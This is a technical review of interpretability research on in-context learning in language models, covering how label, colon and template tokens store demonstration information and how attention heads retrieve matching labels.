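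Alignment at the colon rose through layers 0 to 28 and then stayed high. It was higher than at the label token, even though the label token starts with an advantage. Before the first layer, every "Positive" has the same vector, so texts with the same label are automatically neighbours, and BGE M3 also tends to put texts of the same class together. If the two labels were equally common and BGE M3 grouped the texts perfectly by class, both sets of 64 neighbours would come from the same 256 texts and overlap by about 0.25, twice the chance level, before the label token had received anything from the review.

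*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that greater model width or depth can inflate similarity scores of this kind. But agreement about close neighbours, which kernel alignment measures, largely remained after the paper's correction for this. Comparing two tokens within one model should also be safer than comparing models of different sizes.

A second test used a centroid classifier to check whether the colon encodes the class in a simple form. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) had introduced this classifier as a way to get better answers from a model. The classifier averages the vectors of the labelled examples in each class and gives a new text the class whose average is closest. The boundary between two classes is flat, so the classifier works only if the classes are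 linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them. At layer 34 of Llama 3 70B, it reached 84.27% accuracy, against 66.19% for the answers of the full model. The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from 256 labelled examples while the model learned from four. Still, the result shows that most of what the task requires is present by layer 34.

A poor result on such a test would be harder to interpret. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) gave Ministral 3 3B nine labelled images from three classes and asked it to label a tenth. A centroid classifier applied to the token before the label did little better than chance. They then trained a linear projection, which keeps some directions in the vectors and discards the rest. Accuracy on the projected vectors rose from layer 6 and peaked at about 90% in layer 16, and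 most of it came from only about ten of the 3,072 dimensions. Removing 15 of the projection's main dimensions from the model at that layer lowered the model's own accuracy by 12.9 points, from 82.4%, while removing 128 random dimensions lowered it by 1.9 points. The model had therefore been using class information that the plain centroid classifier missed.

It is less clear how much the demonstrations contribute to the encoding. Cho and colleagues found that alignment at the colon improved with more demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the model encoded texts less well when they were hard for it to predict, but this difference disappeared with eight demonstrations. Cho, Sakai and colleagues likewise saw little linear separation between classes without demonstrations, and the separation grew with each increase in the number of demonstrations.

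Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*. They trained a logistic classifier on the vectors at the final position of Llama2-70B, which also has 80 layers. It separated the classes almost as well without demonstrations as with eight, although the model's own accuracy differed by 80% between the two conditions. The choice of classifier may explain the disagreement. A logistic classifier can pick out a faint difference between classes and ignore the rest of the vector, while distances to a centroid depend on how much the class stands out. If so, demonstrations mostly strengthen a distinction that the model already makes.

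### From the colon to the label token

Cho and colleagues tested whether this encoding moves to the label by measuring the alignment between the colon at one layer and the label token at the next. They used the labels A, B and C to reduce the alignment that meaningful labels would have from the start. Alignment rose slowly at first, then jumped once the encoding at the colon had stopped improving.

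They also counted the heads that could do the copying. A head qualified if the label token's attention to the colon was at least five times what it would be if attention were spread evenly. In a context of 100 tokens, that threshold is 5%. The number of these heads peaked in the same layers as the jump.

Replacing the correct labels with wrong ones barely changed the count. It could have changed, because a head's query vector at the label token can reflect which label it is, and a head could attend less to the colon when the text and label don't match. A centroid classifier trained only on colons could also recognise the class of a review from the label token after it, whether the label was right or wrong. The representation of a "Positive" label after a hostile review therefore contains information about both the word "Positive" and the review's hostility. The classifier's accuracy at the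 label tokens declined after layer 35, so the colon and the label share this information in only some of the layers.

The copying is also not specific to labels. Cho and colleagues measured how much attention each token gives to the one before it, and label tokens looked much like any others. This amends the anchor hypothesis. A model that passes information from each token to the next throughout a text doesn't have to single out label tokens for storage, and they may matter mainly because later heads read them. There may still be some preference for labels. In a single prompt that Gao and Gao traced through Qwen3-4B, attention heads in every layer wrote more at the labels and arrows than at the words of the sentences.

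Cho and colleagues also argue that label tokens do not collect information from the text directly, explicitly rebutting Wang and colleagues' account. Their evidence comes from cutting attention links. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they cut a link in every layer.

| Change | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link from each demonstration's text to its colon | −30.60 | −29.10 |
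| Cut the link from each colon to its label | −3.42 | −1.27 |
| Remove the demonstrations entirely | −17.90 | −4.28 |

They argue that if label tokens read the text directly, the first cut should do little harm, but it does a great deal. However, the cut does much more harm than having no demonstrations at all, so it must mislead the model as well as withhold information. Cho and colleagues suggest that, in prompts where the correct label never appears, this happens because colons that have received no text all look alike, so later heads match the test input's colon to the wrong ones. The same could happen in ordinary prompts.

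The second row of the table also counts against their argument. If the text's encoding could reach the label only through the colon, cutting the link between them should remove most of the benefit of the demonstrations, but in Llama 3 8B it removes about a fifth. The label tokens probably have another source, most likely the text itself.

A broader intervention by Yang and colleagues leaves the same uncertainty. When they zeroed the output of the top 10% of previous-token heads in Llama2-70B, accuracy fell from 80.57% to 33.11%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 79.13%. Heads that copy from the preceding token are clearly essential, but this ablation disabled them everywhere in the prompt. It also made the classes harder to separate at the final position, so much of the drop in accuracy may have come from a poorer encoding of the test input.

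Patching gives more direct evidence that the label tokens hold what the model needs. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), a retitled version of Zheng and colleagues' study, again uses the task of sorting random strings by length. Zheng and colleagues gave the model dummy demonstrations, from which it couldn't learn the rule, and then replaced the vectors at the answer positions with those from a prompt with real demonstrations. Doing this in the middle layers restored performance, so the necessary information is at the answer positions. But because the patch replaced the entire vector, the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of what the model has stored about the text.

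### A key and a value at the same position

To use a demonstration, a later head needs the class of the demonstration's text and the label that followed. Gao and Gao found that the label token holds both, and that heads use the key matrix to extract the class of the preceding sentence and the value matrix to extract the identity of the label.

Suppose the vector at a label token had only two numbers. The first is +1 after a pleasant sentence and −1 after an unpleasant one. The second is +1 for foo and −1 for bar. "A lovely evening -> foo" then gives (+1, +1). A head that attends to labels after pleasant sentences matches on the first number and copies the second, which represents foo. If the label changes to bar, the vector becomes (+1, −1), and the head still attends to the label but copies bar. If the sentence changes to a complaint instead, the vector becomes (−1, +1), and the head no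 longer attends to the label, even though it is still foo.

Real vectors are much less tidy, so Gao and Gao used activation patching to test whether the two kinds of information are separate in this way. In one experiment they swapped foo and bar throughout the prompt without changing the sentences. In the other they replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class and kept all the labels the same. They then patched either the keys or the values at the label tokens from the altered prompt into the original run. They did this for the eight reader heads in Qwen3-4B that picked out matching labels most sharply. Reader heads are the later heads that attend from the final position to label tokens of the matching class.

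| Change to the prompt | Effect of the whole change (nats) | Eight readers' keys | Eight readers' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Change one sentence to the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| Change one sentence within its class | +0.08 | within ±0.06 | within ±0.06 |

When the labels changed, the values lowered the margin and the keys did not, whereas when a sentence's class changed, the keys lowered it and the values did not. In the control in the bottom row, replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length made almost no difference, so the effect in the row above comes from the class and not from the new wording.

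The separation isn't perfect. The keys hold some information about the label's identity, since patching them after the label exchange raised the margin by 0.56 nats (95% interval 0.44 to 0.69). The eight readers also account for only about 30% of the first change and 19% of the second. Patching the values of all the heads in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the label exchange's effect. In Qwen3-4B, each group of four heads shares its keys and values, and three of the 72 groups in those nine layers accounted for about half of the effect.

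Gao and Gao also patched the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer at once, which reproduced the full −7.18 nats. They point out that we learn nothing about the model from this, because the two prompts differ only at the label tokens, and the difference can reach other positions only through those tokens' keys and values. The patch would therefore reproduce the full effect in any transformer, even an untrained one.

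Gao and Gao report the same separation in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, but their table of effects gives separate figures for keys and values only for Qwen3-4B. For SmolLM3, it gives a combined figure of −2.94 of −5.55 nats in layers 21 to 29. For Llama's label exchange, it lists only the uninformative patch in every layer. Changing a sentence's class also had a much smaller effect in these two models than in Qwen3-4B, −0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and −0.23 in Llama. The evidence that label tokens hold a separable key and value is therefore good for Qwen3-4B and suggestive for the other two models.

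### The heads that write the class

The label token's starting vector already encodes which label it is, but the class of the sentence has to come from other positions. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, Gao and Gao trace this transfer to about twenty writer heads in layers 10 to 23. These heads attend from the label token back to the words of the sentence it labels, then add the class to the residual stream at the label.

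For each task, the model components that write the class into the label token's vector add it along a single direction, which is the same whether the label is foo or bar. Sentences from the two classes move the vector in opposite ways along this direction.

No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, but the top twenty together account for 64% to 92%. Removing six heads identified as writing class information to the label tokens did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. The attention pattern of such a head correctly shows that it moves class information to the label, but not that the model needs it.

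Writing the class into the label tokens also seems to work better when it is spread over several layers. In SmolLM3-3B, which has 36 layers, Gao and Gao added the class direction to the label tokens by hand, in prompts where the model had failed to learn the link between class and label. They also supplied the class of the test input. They added the same total amount in both columns of each row.

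| Amount added | All in layer 16 | Split over layers 12, 14, 16 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +0.37 nats | +0.56 nats |
| Double | +0.20 nats | +0.69 nats |

Gao and Gao think that each layer processes what the previous layers added, so a single large addition misses some of this processing. Another possible reason is that adding everything at once pushes the vector outside the range that later layers normally receive. The fall at double the amount would fit either explanation.

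The writer heads attend to the words of the sentence, whereas Cho and colleagues' copying heads attend to the colon. Cutting the link from colon to label has a small effect, which suggests that both routes exist in the same model. The balance between them may depend on the model and the prompt, since Gao and Gao used an arrow where Cho and colleagues used words such as "sentiment:".

### Classes the model cannot use

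If the writers copy a class that the model has already worked out, the model should be unable to learn from demonstrations of a class it does not represent. Gao and Gao found that models never linked labels to word parity (an odd-or-even property), a word's third letter, or rules about digits, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. None of these classes was linearly separable at the arrow in any layer. The classes that the models did learn became separable fairly early, with a sentence's language separable by layer 8 and its topic and sentiment by layer 13.

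This is a correlation. Properties like parity differ from sentiment in many ways, and whatever stops a model from representing them linearly might also interfere with later steps. Gao and Gao therefore tried to supply the missing class in prompts about parity. They wrote the class direction into the label tokens of the matching class at layer 16, and also at the test input's arrow. Accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 71%. Writing the direction into the wrong label tokens made the results worse.

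The experiment shows that the rest of the mechanism can use a class that the model failed to compute. It does not show that the label tokens were the only obstacle. Writing the class at only the label tokens or only the test input had almost no effect. Writing it at both identified which demonstrations matched the test input, so the model only had to find their labels and copy them, and it still got 29% of the answers wrong.

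*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) supports the idea that representation limits learning. It examines a related question, whether a model encodes which task the demonstrations show, such as finding the first noun in a sentence or the first verb. The more clearly a model's intermediate vectors distinguished the tasks, the better the model performed. This held for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the earlier layers improved both the encoding and the performance more than fine-tuning the later ones, as would be expected if the encoding limits performance.

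They found more direct evidence in a 12-layer transformer they trained on four kinds of regression problem. Replacing its layer-5 vectors with the average for a different kind of problem greatly increased its errors, while using the average for the right kind reduced them. These results concern the task as a whole, though. A model could recognise that it should sort words by parity without being able to tell which words are odd.

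The order in which the steps develop during pretraining is also consistent with such a limit. In Pythia-6.9B, Cho and colleagues found that text encoding grew fastest. Accuracy on film reviews improved only at around 50,000 training steps, after encoding, copying and reading had all become strong.

### How shallow the gathering is

Wang and colleagues placed the gathering stage in the shallow layers. The later studies put most of it further up.

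| Model | Measurement | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Cutting label tokens off from earlier text changes the output | First 5 of 48 | First 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | The colon's encoding of the text improves | 0 to 28 of 80 | First 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | Colon and label token share the encoding, before a decline | Up to 35 of 80 | First 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | Writer heads add the class to label tokens | 10 to 23 of 36 | 28% to 67% |
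| Llama-3.2-3B | Other positions read the class from label tokens | 7 to 20 of 28 | 25% to 75% |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be read as a single sequence across layers. The last row comes from patching the label tokens' keys and values, which shows where in the model other positions use the class, not where heads write it. Layers 7 to 13 and layers 14 to 20 each carried −0.15 of the −0.23 nats. These add up to more than the whole effect, so the two bands must partly carry the same information.

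The stages also overlap. Qwen3-4B's writers extend to layer 23, while its main reader layers begin at 21. Cho and colleagues saw the clearest sequence in Llama 3 70B, which they chose partly because its many layers make the order easier to see. In Llama 3 8B and the two Falcon models, encoding, copying and reading were not clearly separated by layer.

The claim that "shallow layers gather information" therefore needs two qualifications. First, the class of a demonstration mostly reaches its label token between about a quarter and two thirds of the way through the model, which is shallow only compared with the layers where the final position uses that information most. This fits the earlier suggestion that the first tenth of the layers mainly supplies the format of the prompt. Second, the label token gathers only some of the information in its text. The colon before it encodes the text better,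 and in Gao and Gao's experiments, the class was the only stored information about a sentence that noticeably affected the answer.

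## Do other tokens and earlier demonstrations carry information too?

A model may also store information from its demonstrations in tokens other than the labels. In the anchor study, the stored label vectors did not work without the vectors of the template words, and Cho and colleagues found that the colon before a label encodes the text better than the label does. The demonstrations may also depend on one another, because each one can draw on all those before it.

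### Hiding one kind of token at a time

In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Bai and colleagues sorted the tokens of the demonstrations into three kinds, besides the labels:

- Template tokens, such as "Article:", "Answer:" and the line breaks.
- Stopwords, meaning punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".
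- Content tokens, meaning all the other words in the demonstrations' texts.

Bai and colleagues let the model process the whole prompt as usual, then stopped the test input from attending to one kind of token. This limited the information the test input could get from the demonstrations but left the demonstrations' vectors unchanged. The test input could always attend to the label tokens and to an instruction that listed the possible labels.

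Bai and colleagues used four demonstrations per prompt and six datasets. Four datasets covered film reviews, question types, news topics and encyclopedia topics, and the other two covered whether one statement follows from another. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points. Line breaks count as both template tokens and stopwords, so they also ran versions that left line breaks visible.

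| Model | Accuracy with nothing hidden (%) | Content hidden | Stopwords and line breaks hidden | Stopwords alone hidden | Template and line breaks hidden | Template words alone hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 74.8 | −2.0 | −9.1 | −0.9 | −37.6 | −12.8 |
| Llama 13B | 70.4 | +0.2 | −2.4 | −0.2 | −31.5 | −17.9 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | −1.5 | −4.3 | −1.0 | −32.7 | −9.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7 | −3.8 | −2.5 | −0.4 | −32.8 | −7.7 |
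| Llama 2 13B | 73.6 | −1.3 | −2.9 | −1.0 | −33.5 | −2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −22.8 | −3.8 |

Hiding the content words reduced performance very little, although they far outnumber the other tokens. With the Llama tokenizer, the demonstrations in a prompt had on average about 221 content tokens, 45 stopwords and 53 template tokens. When the test input could attend to only the labels and ten random tokens of one kind, Mistral 7B scored 76.3% with template tokens, 70.8% with stopwords and 58.0% with content tokens.

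Bai and colleagues call template tokens and stopwords "performance-critical", meaning that accuracy depends directly on whether the test input can attend to their vectors. The results with line breaks left visible support a narrower claim. Hiding the other stopwords lowered accuracy by at most one point in these models, so line breaks account for most of the stopwords' apparent effect. They also account for more than half of the template tokens' effect in every model except Llama 13B, where they account for slightly less than half.

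### Hidden words and deleted words

In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues deleted the content words from the demonstrations instead of hiding them. Accuracy was much lower, which shows that the content words still matter.

| Model | Content hidden (%) | Content deleted (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 57.1 | 44.3 | 12.8 |
| Llama 7B | 72.8 | 54.9 | 17.9 |
| Llama 13B | 70.6 | 65.1 | 5.5 |
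| Llama 33B | 80.1 | 70.4 | 9.7 |

Suppose a demonstration consists of an article about a radio company, followed by "Answer: Business". Hiding the article's words from the test input doesn't keep their information out of "Answer", the colon, "Business" and the line break, because all of these tokens could still attend to the article. Deleting the words prevents any other token from receiving that information. But deletion also leaves odd fragments of text, which may confuse the model and account for some of the difference between the two methods.

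The comparison does not show which tokens collected the information, because the labels were visible throughout and could have held all of it. In a further test, the labels were also hidden, so the test input could attend only to the instruction and the template tokens. Average accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.8% in Llama 33B, and by about as much in the two smaller Llama models.

This loss varied widely between tasks. On news topics, Llama 33B still scored 77.3%, but it scored 70.2% without any demonstrations, so the template tokens added only about seven points. On film reviews, it dropped from 95.2% to 17.3%, then recovered to 88.9% when the colons were hidden too. Guessing would score about 50%, far above 17.3%, so the model must often have given answers that weren't valid labels.

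The same problem affects the largest drops in the first table. With the template and line breaks hidden, Llama 2 7B scored 0.9% on news topics, where guessing among the four labels would give 25%. Template tokens clearly help the model predict that a label should come next, but hiding them completely cannot show whether they also carry the content of the demonstrations.

The wording of the template also matters. Replacing it with the same random strings in every demonstration lowered Llama 13B's average accuracy from 70.4% to 49.3%, and using different random strings in each demonstration lowered it to 24.3%. Repetition may help because the template words after the test input can then match their earlier copies, much as an induction head matches a repeated token.

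### Connections between demonstrations

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) used a more selective intervention on Gemma-2 2B, which has 26 layers. The tasks were to copy a word, capitalise it, put a verb into the past tense, name a country's capital or name an athlete's sport. Each demonstration consisted of an input, a tab and an output, which serves as the label. For example, the input "Georgia" was paired with the output "Tbilisi".

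To cut the connection from one position to another, they replaced the keys and values that the second position reads from the first. The replacements came from a prompt with the same tabs and line breaks but random words for all the inputs and outputs. They did this in every layer and head at once, while all other positions still read the original keys and values.

They first kept only the connections that the simplest version of the anchor hypothesis requires: from each input to its own output, from each output to the final position, and from the test input to the final position. They call this the parallel circuit because it processes each demonstration separately. Then they looked for the fewest extra connections that would restore most of the accuracy. These are the results with ten demonstrations.

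| Task | All connections (%) | Parallel circuit (%) | With added connections (%) | Connections added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100 | 96 | 96 | None |
| Past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 | From the previous input and output |
| Athlete's sport | 91 | 80 | 87 | From the previous input and output |
| Country's capital | 88 | 41 | 80 | From the previous input and output |
| Capitalisation | 99 | 55 | 97 | From all earlier outputs to later ones |

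Each test set had only 100 inputs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large gaps for capitals and capitalisation show that processing demonstrations separately is not enough for every task. In Gemma-2 27B, the parallel circuit reached 80% on capitals, against 89% for the full model, so larger models may depend less on connections between demonstrations for that task. The 27B model still needed these connections for capitalisation, where the parallel circuit reached 34% and the full model reached 100%.

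Bakalova and colleagues then made narrower changes to the prompts to find out what the added connections carry. For capitals, replacing the earlier cities with other cities made no significant difference, while replacing them with random words lowered accuracy. The connections between inputs behaved the same way with countries. The added connections therefore carry the type of word in the earlier demonstrations, and which word it is seems not to matter. When this information was missing, the model more often copied a word from the prompt.

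A gradient-based search for the heads involved, using three demonstrations, found these connections mostly in the lower half of the model, and those from the outputs to the final position mostly in the middle and upper layers. "Contextualize-then-aggregate" refers to this order, in which each demonstration's representation first takes in information from earlier demonstrations and the final position then combines the representations.

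In the same experiments, cutting all connections through the tabs and line breaks, except the final tab, lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points in four tasks and did no harm in the fifth. In Gemma-2 9B the loss was at most 3 points. Because the replacement prompts had the same tabs and line breaks, these cuts removed information about the words but kept the format. The separators therefore mainly provide format in these tasks. Loss of format could also explain much of the damage that Bai and colleagues found, though they used longer texts and templates containing words, so their template tokens may store more information.

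Some connections between demonstrations also matter in much longer prompts. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), Bertsch and colleagues prompted a long-context version of Llama 2 with 500 demonstrations from Banking-77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank. When each block of 50 demonstrations could attend only to itself, the previous block and the first block, the model reached 94% of its performance with full attention. With access to only one of those two other blocks, it did not come close to its full-attention performance. A demonstration evidently does not need to attend to all 499 others, but the first block may have helped partly as an attention sink. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025) uses a similar pattern to process new blocks of demonstrations without reprocessing the whole collection.

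### A demonstration that fits two rules

Context from earlier demonstrations should matter most when a demonstration is ambiguous:

```
walk -> walked
put -> put
hit -> hit
notice ->
```

The second and third lines fit both copying the verb and putting it into the past tense. Only the first line shows that the right answer is "noticed". The output "put" can attend to "walked", so the model could store "past tense" at "put". If the line with "put" came first, the causal mask would prevent this.

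Bakalova and colleagues tested prompts of this kind. With three demonstrations, two of them ambiguous, Gemma-2 2B answered 66% of prompts correctly when it used all its connections and 34% when limited to the parallel circuit. This table gives the results with ten demonstrations.

| Connections kept | None ambiguous (%) | Seven ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99 | 95 |
| All except through tabs and line breaks | 92 | 85 |
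| Parallel circuit, plus the previous input and output | 94 | 68 |
| Parallel circuit | 93 | 56 |

Most errors were copies of the test verb. Restoring a larger set of connections, including several through the tab separators, raised accuracy to about 90% on the prompts with seven ambiguous demonstrations. The separators therefore do more here than signal the format.

Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on clear demonstrations changing how the model represents the ambiguous ones, as in the example with "put". They replaced the keys and values that the final position reads from the ambiguous outputs with those from a prompt in which every demonstration was ambiguous. Accuracy stayed at 90%, so whatever the ambiguous outputs had taken in from the clear ones made no difference to the answer.

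Replacing what the final position reads from the clear outputs cut accuracy to 2% when the replacements came from a fully ambiguous prompt. This is unsurprising, because nothing the final position read then pointed to the past tense. But accuracy also fell, to 46%, when the replacements came from a prompt with only clear demonstrations. What the clear outputs carry must therefore change when ambiguous demonstrations come before them, and the model needs this change to answer well.

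For example, suppose each of three clear demonstrations adds 1 point for the past tense, and each of seven ambiguous ones adds 0.5 points for copying. Copying then has the higher score, 3.5 to 3. If the earlier ambiguous demonstrations cause each clear one to count double, the past tense has the higher score, 6 to 3.5, even though the ambiguous ones still add points for copying.

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified one way clear demonstrations can gain this extra weight. Working mainly with the same model, they studied the heads that carry a summary of the task to the final position. When there were two ambiguous demonstrations for each clear one, these heads attended more to the clear ones, even when the demonstrations could not attend to each other. The difference was larger when they could.

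They measured how concentrated the attention was with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log n

Here p_i is demonstration i's share of the total attention on all n demonstrations. An even split gives H = 1, and attention to a single demonstration gives H = 0. Connections between demonstrations lowered H by 0.08 to 0.15 on average in ambiguous prompts but barely changed it in ordinary ones. For comparison, going from an even split among three demonstrations to shares of 60%, 20% and 20% lowers H by about 0.13.

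They also measured separately how these connections affect where the heads attend and what those heads copy. The changes to queries and keys improved the summary most consistently, while the changes to values helped only in some cases. This supports the idea that context mainly helps the model give more weight to clear demonstrations. However, they tested the extracted summary in a prompt without demonstrations, which is not quite the same as testing how the model answers the original prompt.

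### Storage sites by type of task

For simple operations on words, there is also evidence that the demonstrations' output tokens hold enough information to determine which task the model performs. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five demonstrations of repeating a word. They replaced the vectors at all the output tokens in layer 8 with averages from prompts about writing words in capitals. The model then wrote the test word in capitals in 94% of 50 trials. Replacing the vectors at the input tokens, or those of the last demonstration alone, never had this effect.

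The transfer worked for few pairs of tasks. Across all 56 pairs, the average success rate was 16.7%, and 40 pairs were below 10%. Even adding a full stop to each capitalised output prevented the transfer. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the output tokens store the form of the answer more than an abstract rule. The other tasks may still be stored in these tokens, since averaged vectors from one prompt may not work in another.

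| Type of task | Best-supported storage site | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class labelling with arbitrary labels | Label tokens, which hold the class and the label | The evidence for separate keys and values is strong only in Qwen3-4B |
| Classification with ordinary labels | Label tokens, with template tokens and line breaks also needed | Template tokens may supply the format, the content or both |
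| Simple operations on words | Output tokens, which in some tasks also need context from earlier demonstrations | Most of the causal evidence comes from Gemma-2 models |
| Past tense with ambiguous verbs | Outputs of the clear demonstrations, changed by the ambiguous ones before them | Bakalova and colleagues traced this in one model |

For longer outputs, such as translations, it is still unclear where the model stores information from the demonstrations. Bai and colleagues found that, once again, hiding the template tokens hurt performance more than hiding the content words. But the translated sentences in the demonstrations stayed visible, so the model could still get much of the hidden content from them.

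## How does the final position find the demonstrations that match?

When the model reaches the end of the prompt, each label token already holds its label and the class of the text before it. To answer, the model has to find the labels whose texts belong to the same class as the test input. Consider a prompt with arbitrary labels:

```
A lovely evening with friends -> foo
The soup was cold -> bar
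We danced until midnight ->
```

The lookup has three steps:

1. At the final arrow, attention heads read the words of the test input and write its class, "pleasant", into the residual stream.
2. Heads in later layers turn this class into a query vector and compare it with the key vectors at "foo" and "bar", which carry the classes of the sentences before them.
3. The key at "foo" is the better match, so these heads attend mostly to "foo" and copy its identity to the final position.

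Suppose the query is +1 for a pleasant test input and −1 for an unpleasant one, and the keys encode the demonstrations the same way. For a pleasant test input, the score is +1 at "foo" and −1 at "bar", so "foo" gets e², or about 7.4, times as much attention as "bar". For an unpleasant one, "bar" gets 7.4 times as much as "foo", with no change at the label tokens.

An attention head copies from the same position that it matches on, so the class has to reach the label token before the lookup can work. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows the same dependence in a transformer with two attention layers. The model was trained to label an item from earlier item-label pairs, and it developed the two-step induction mechanism described earlier.

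### Queries and keys as two towers

Wang and colleagues added up the attention of all the heads in a layer, so they could not tell which heads were responsible. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, examined individual heads and the role of each matrix within them. They first gave GPT2-large one short prompt, "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:", which the model correctly continued with "foo".

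They looked at one head in layer 22 of the model's 36 and translated its vectors into words, using the matrix that normally turns the model's final vector into token scores. The value vector at the first "bar" gave words such as "BAR" and "Barron". The key vector at the same position gave "kisses", "love" and "charms", and the query vector at the final position gave words such as "first", "1" and "one". The head therefore seemed to copy the label but find it by matching the word before it. The keys after the two numbers were less clear, mixing "three" and "twelve" with "foo" and "omega".

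Yu and Ananiadou compare the query and key matrices to a two-tower model, a design common in search engines. One tower turns a search request into a vector, the other does the same for each document, and training makes the dot product large when the two belong together. In an attention head, the score for a label token is

score = (W_Q h) · (W_K r) / √d

where h is the residual stream at the final position, r is the residual stream at the label token, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. Because the two matrices are different, h and r don't have to represent the class in the same way. The query and key vectors are also much shorter than the residual stream, so a head can compare classes and ignore most of what else the two positions hold.

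### Removing in-context heads

Yu and Ananiadou ran their main experiments on Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28. The prompts came from five classification datasets, and each had four demonstrations, two labelled foo and two labelled bar.

In each model, they chose six heads that promoted foo and six that promoted bar, and called them in-context heads. Each head had to rank in the top ten on two measures: how much accuracy fell when they zeroed it, and how much its own output raised the probability of the label. These twelve heads are about 1% of the 1,024 in Llama-7B and nearly 3% of the 448 in GPT-J.

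| Model | Correct label | Accuracy with all heads (%) | Six foo heads removed (%) | Six bar heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | foo | 86.0 | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| Llama-7B | bar | 89.0 | 99.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-J | foo | 81.4 | 10.6 | 98.9 |
| GPT-J | bar | 94.1 | 99.9 | 51.4 |

The paper's main result is that removing the six heads for the correct label lowers accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, averaged over four cases. This is not the effect of removing all twelve heads at once. Guessing would give 50%, so the model is mostly giving the other label after the removal.

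A few heads evidently strongly influence which label the model gives. But the table doesn't show that they compare the test input with the demonstrations. If six heads promoted foo regardless of the test input, removing them would also make the model answer bar almost every time.

### Attention weights and copied content

Yu and Ananiadou tested whether the heads compare anything by measuring separately where they attend and what they copy. When foo was correct, Llama-7B's foo heads put 0.742 of their attention on the foo labels and only 0.047 on the bar labels. The value vectors at the two kinds of label were about equally strong. Translated into log-probabilities, they favoured foo by 0.613 at the foo labels and bar by 0.574 at the bar labels. The heads could therefore have copied bar nearly as well as foo, but they hardly attended to the bar labels.

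They then swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, so "bar" became the correct answer. This table shows the change at the positions that matter most for each group of heads.

| Heads and position | Attention | Strength of the content | The two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, foo heads at foo | −21.8% | +26.5% | −12.1% |
| Llama-7B, bar heads at bar | +91.4% | −10.5% | +47.2% |
| GPT-J, foo heads at foo | −43.0% | +13.9% | −40.4% |
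| GPT-J, bar heads at bar | +86.0% | −17.6% | +55.1% |

In every row, the combined contribution moved in the same direction as the attention and opposite to the content, so the attention weights must have caused the shift from foo to bar within these heads.

The table also shows that the foo heads are poor at matching. When bar is the right answer, their attention on foo falls by 21.8%, from 0.742 to about 0.58, but their attention on bar is still only roughly 0.11. They mostly attend to the token foo, and the test input only adjusts how strongly. Llama-7B's bar heads fit the two-tower account better. Their attention is 0.37 on foo and 0.20 on bar when foo is correct, and these numbers roughly reverse when bar is correct.

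A more serious problem with the prompts is that the last two demonstrations always belonged to the class of the test input, so a model could have scored 100% by repeating the most recent label. Swapping the labels moved foo from the matching demonstrations to the others, but it also moved foo further from the end of the prompt. Some of the shift in attention could therefore be due to position, and Yu and Ananiadou found that the order of the demonstrations strongly affected both attention and accuracy.

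### Heads that attend to the wrong labels

In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues counted the heads in Llama 3 70B that attend to labels, using ordinary labels. They included a head if the final position gave the label tokens at least five times the attention they would get from an even spread over the prompt. For four label tokens in a 100-token prompt, this threshold is 0.20 of the head's attention from that position. They counted the head as correct if the labels of the right class received at least the threshold divided by the number of classes, or 0.10 for two classes in this example.

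The second threshold is lenient, because a head could meet it in a prompt with equal numbers of both labels by spreading its attention evenly over the labels. Even so, more than half of the heads that attended to labels did not count as correct. In some cases the prompt did not contain the correct label, since four demonstrations can't cover all six question types in TREC.

The best heads were much more accurate than the average. In layer 31 of 80, Cho and colleagues report a correct rate of 0.95 for one head and 0.00 for another. When they compared the full residual streams at the final position and the label tokens directly, without query or key matrices, little of the attention went to the correct labels. This supports the two-tower account, because it shows that similarity between the raw vectors isn't enough and that a head has to learn which parts to compare.

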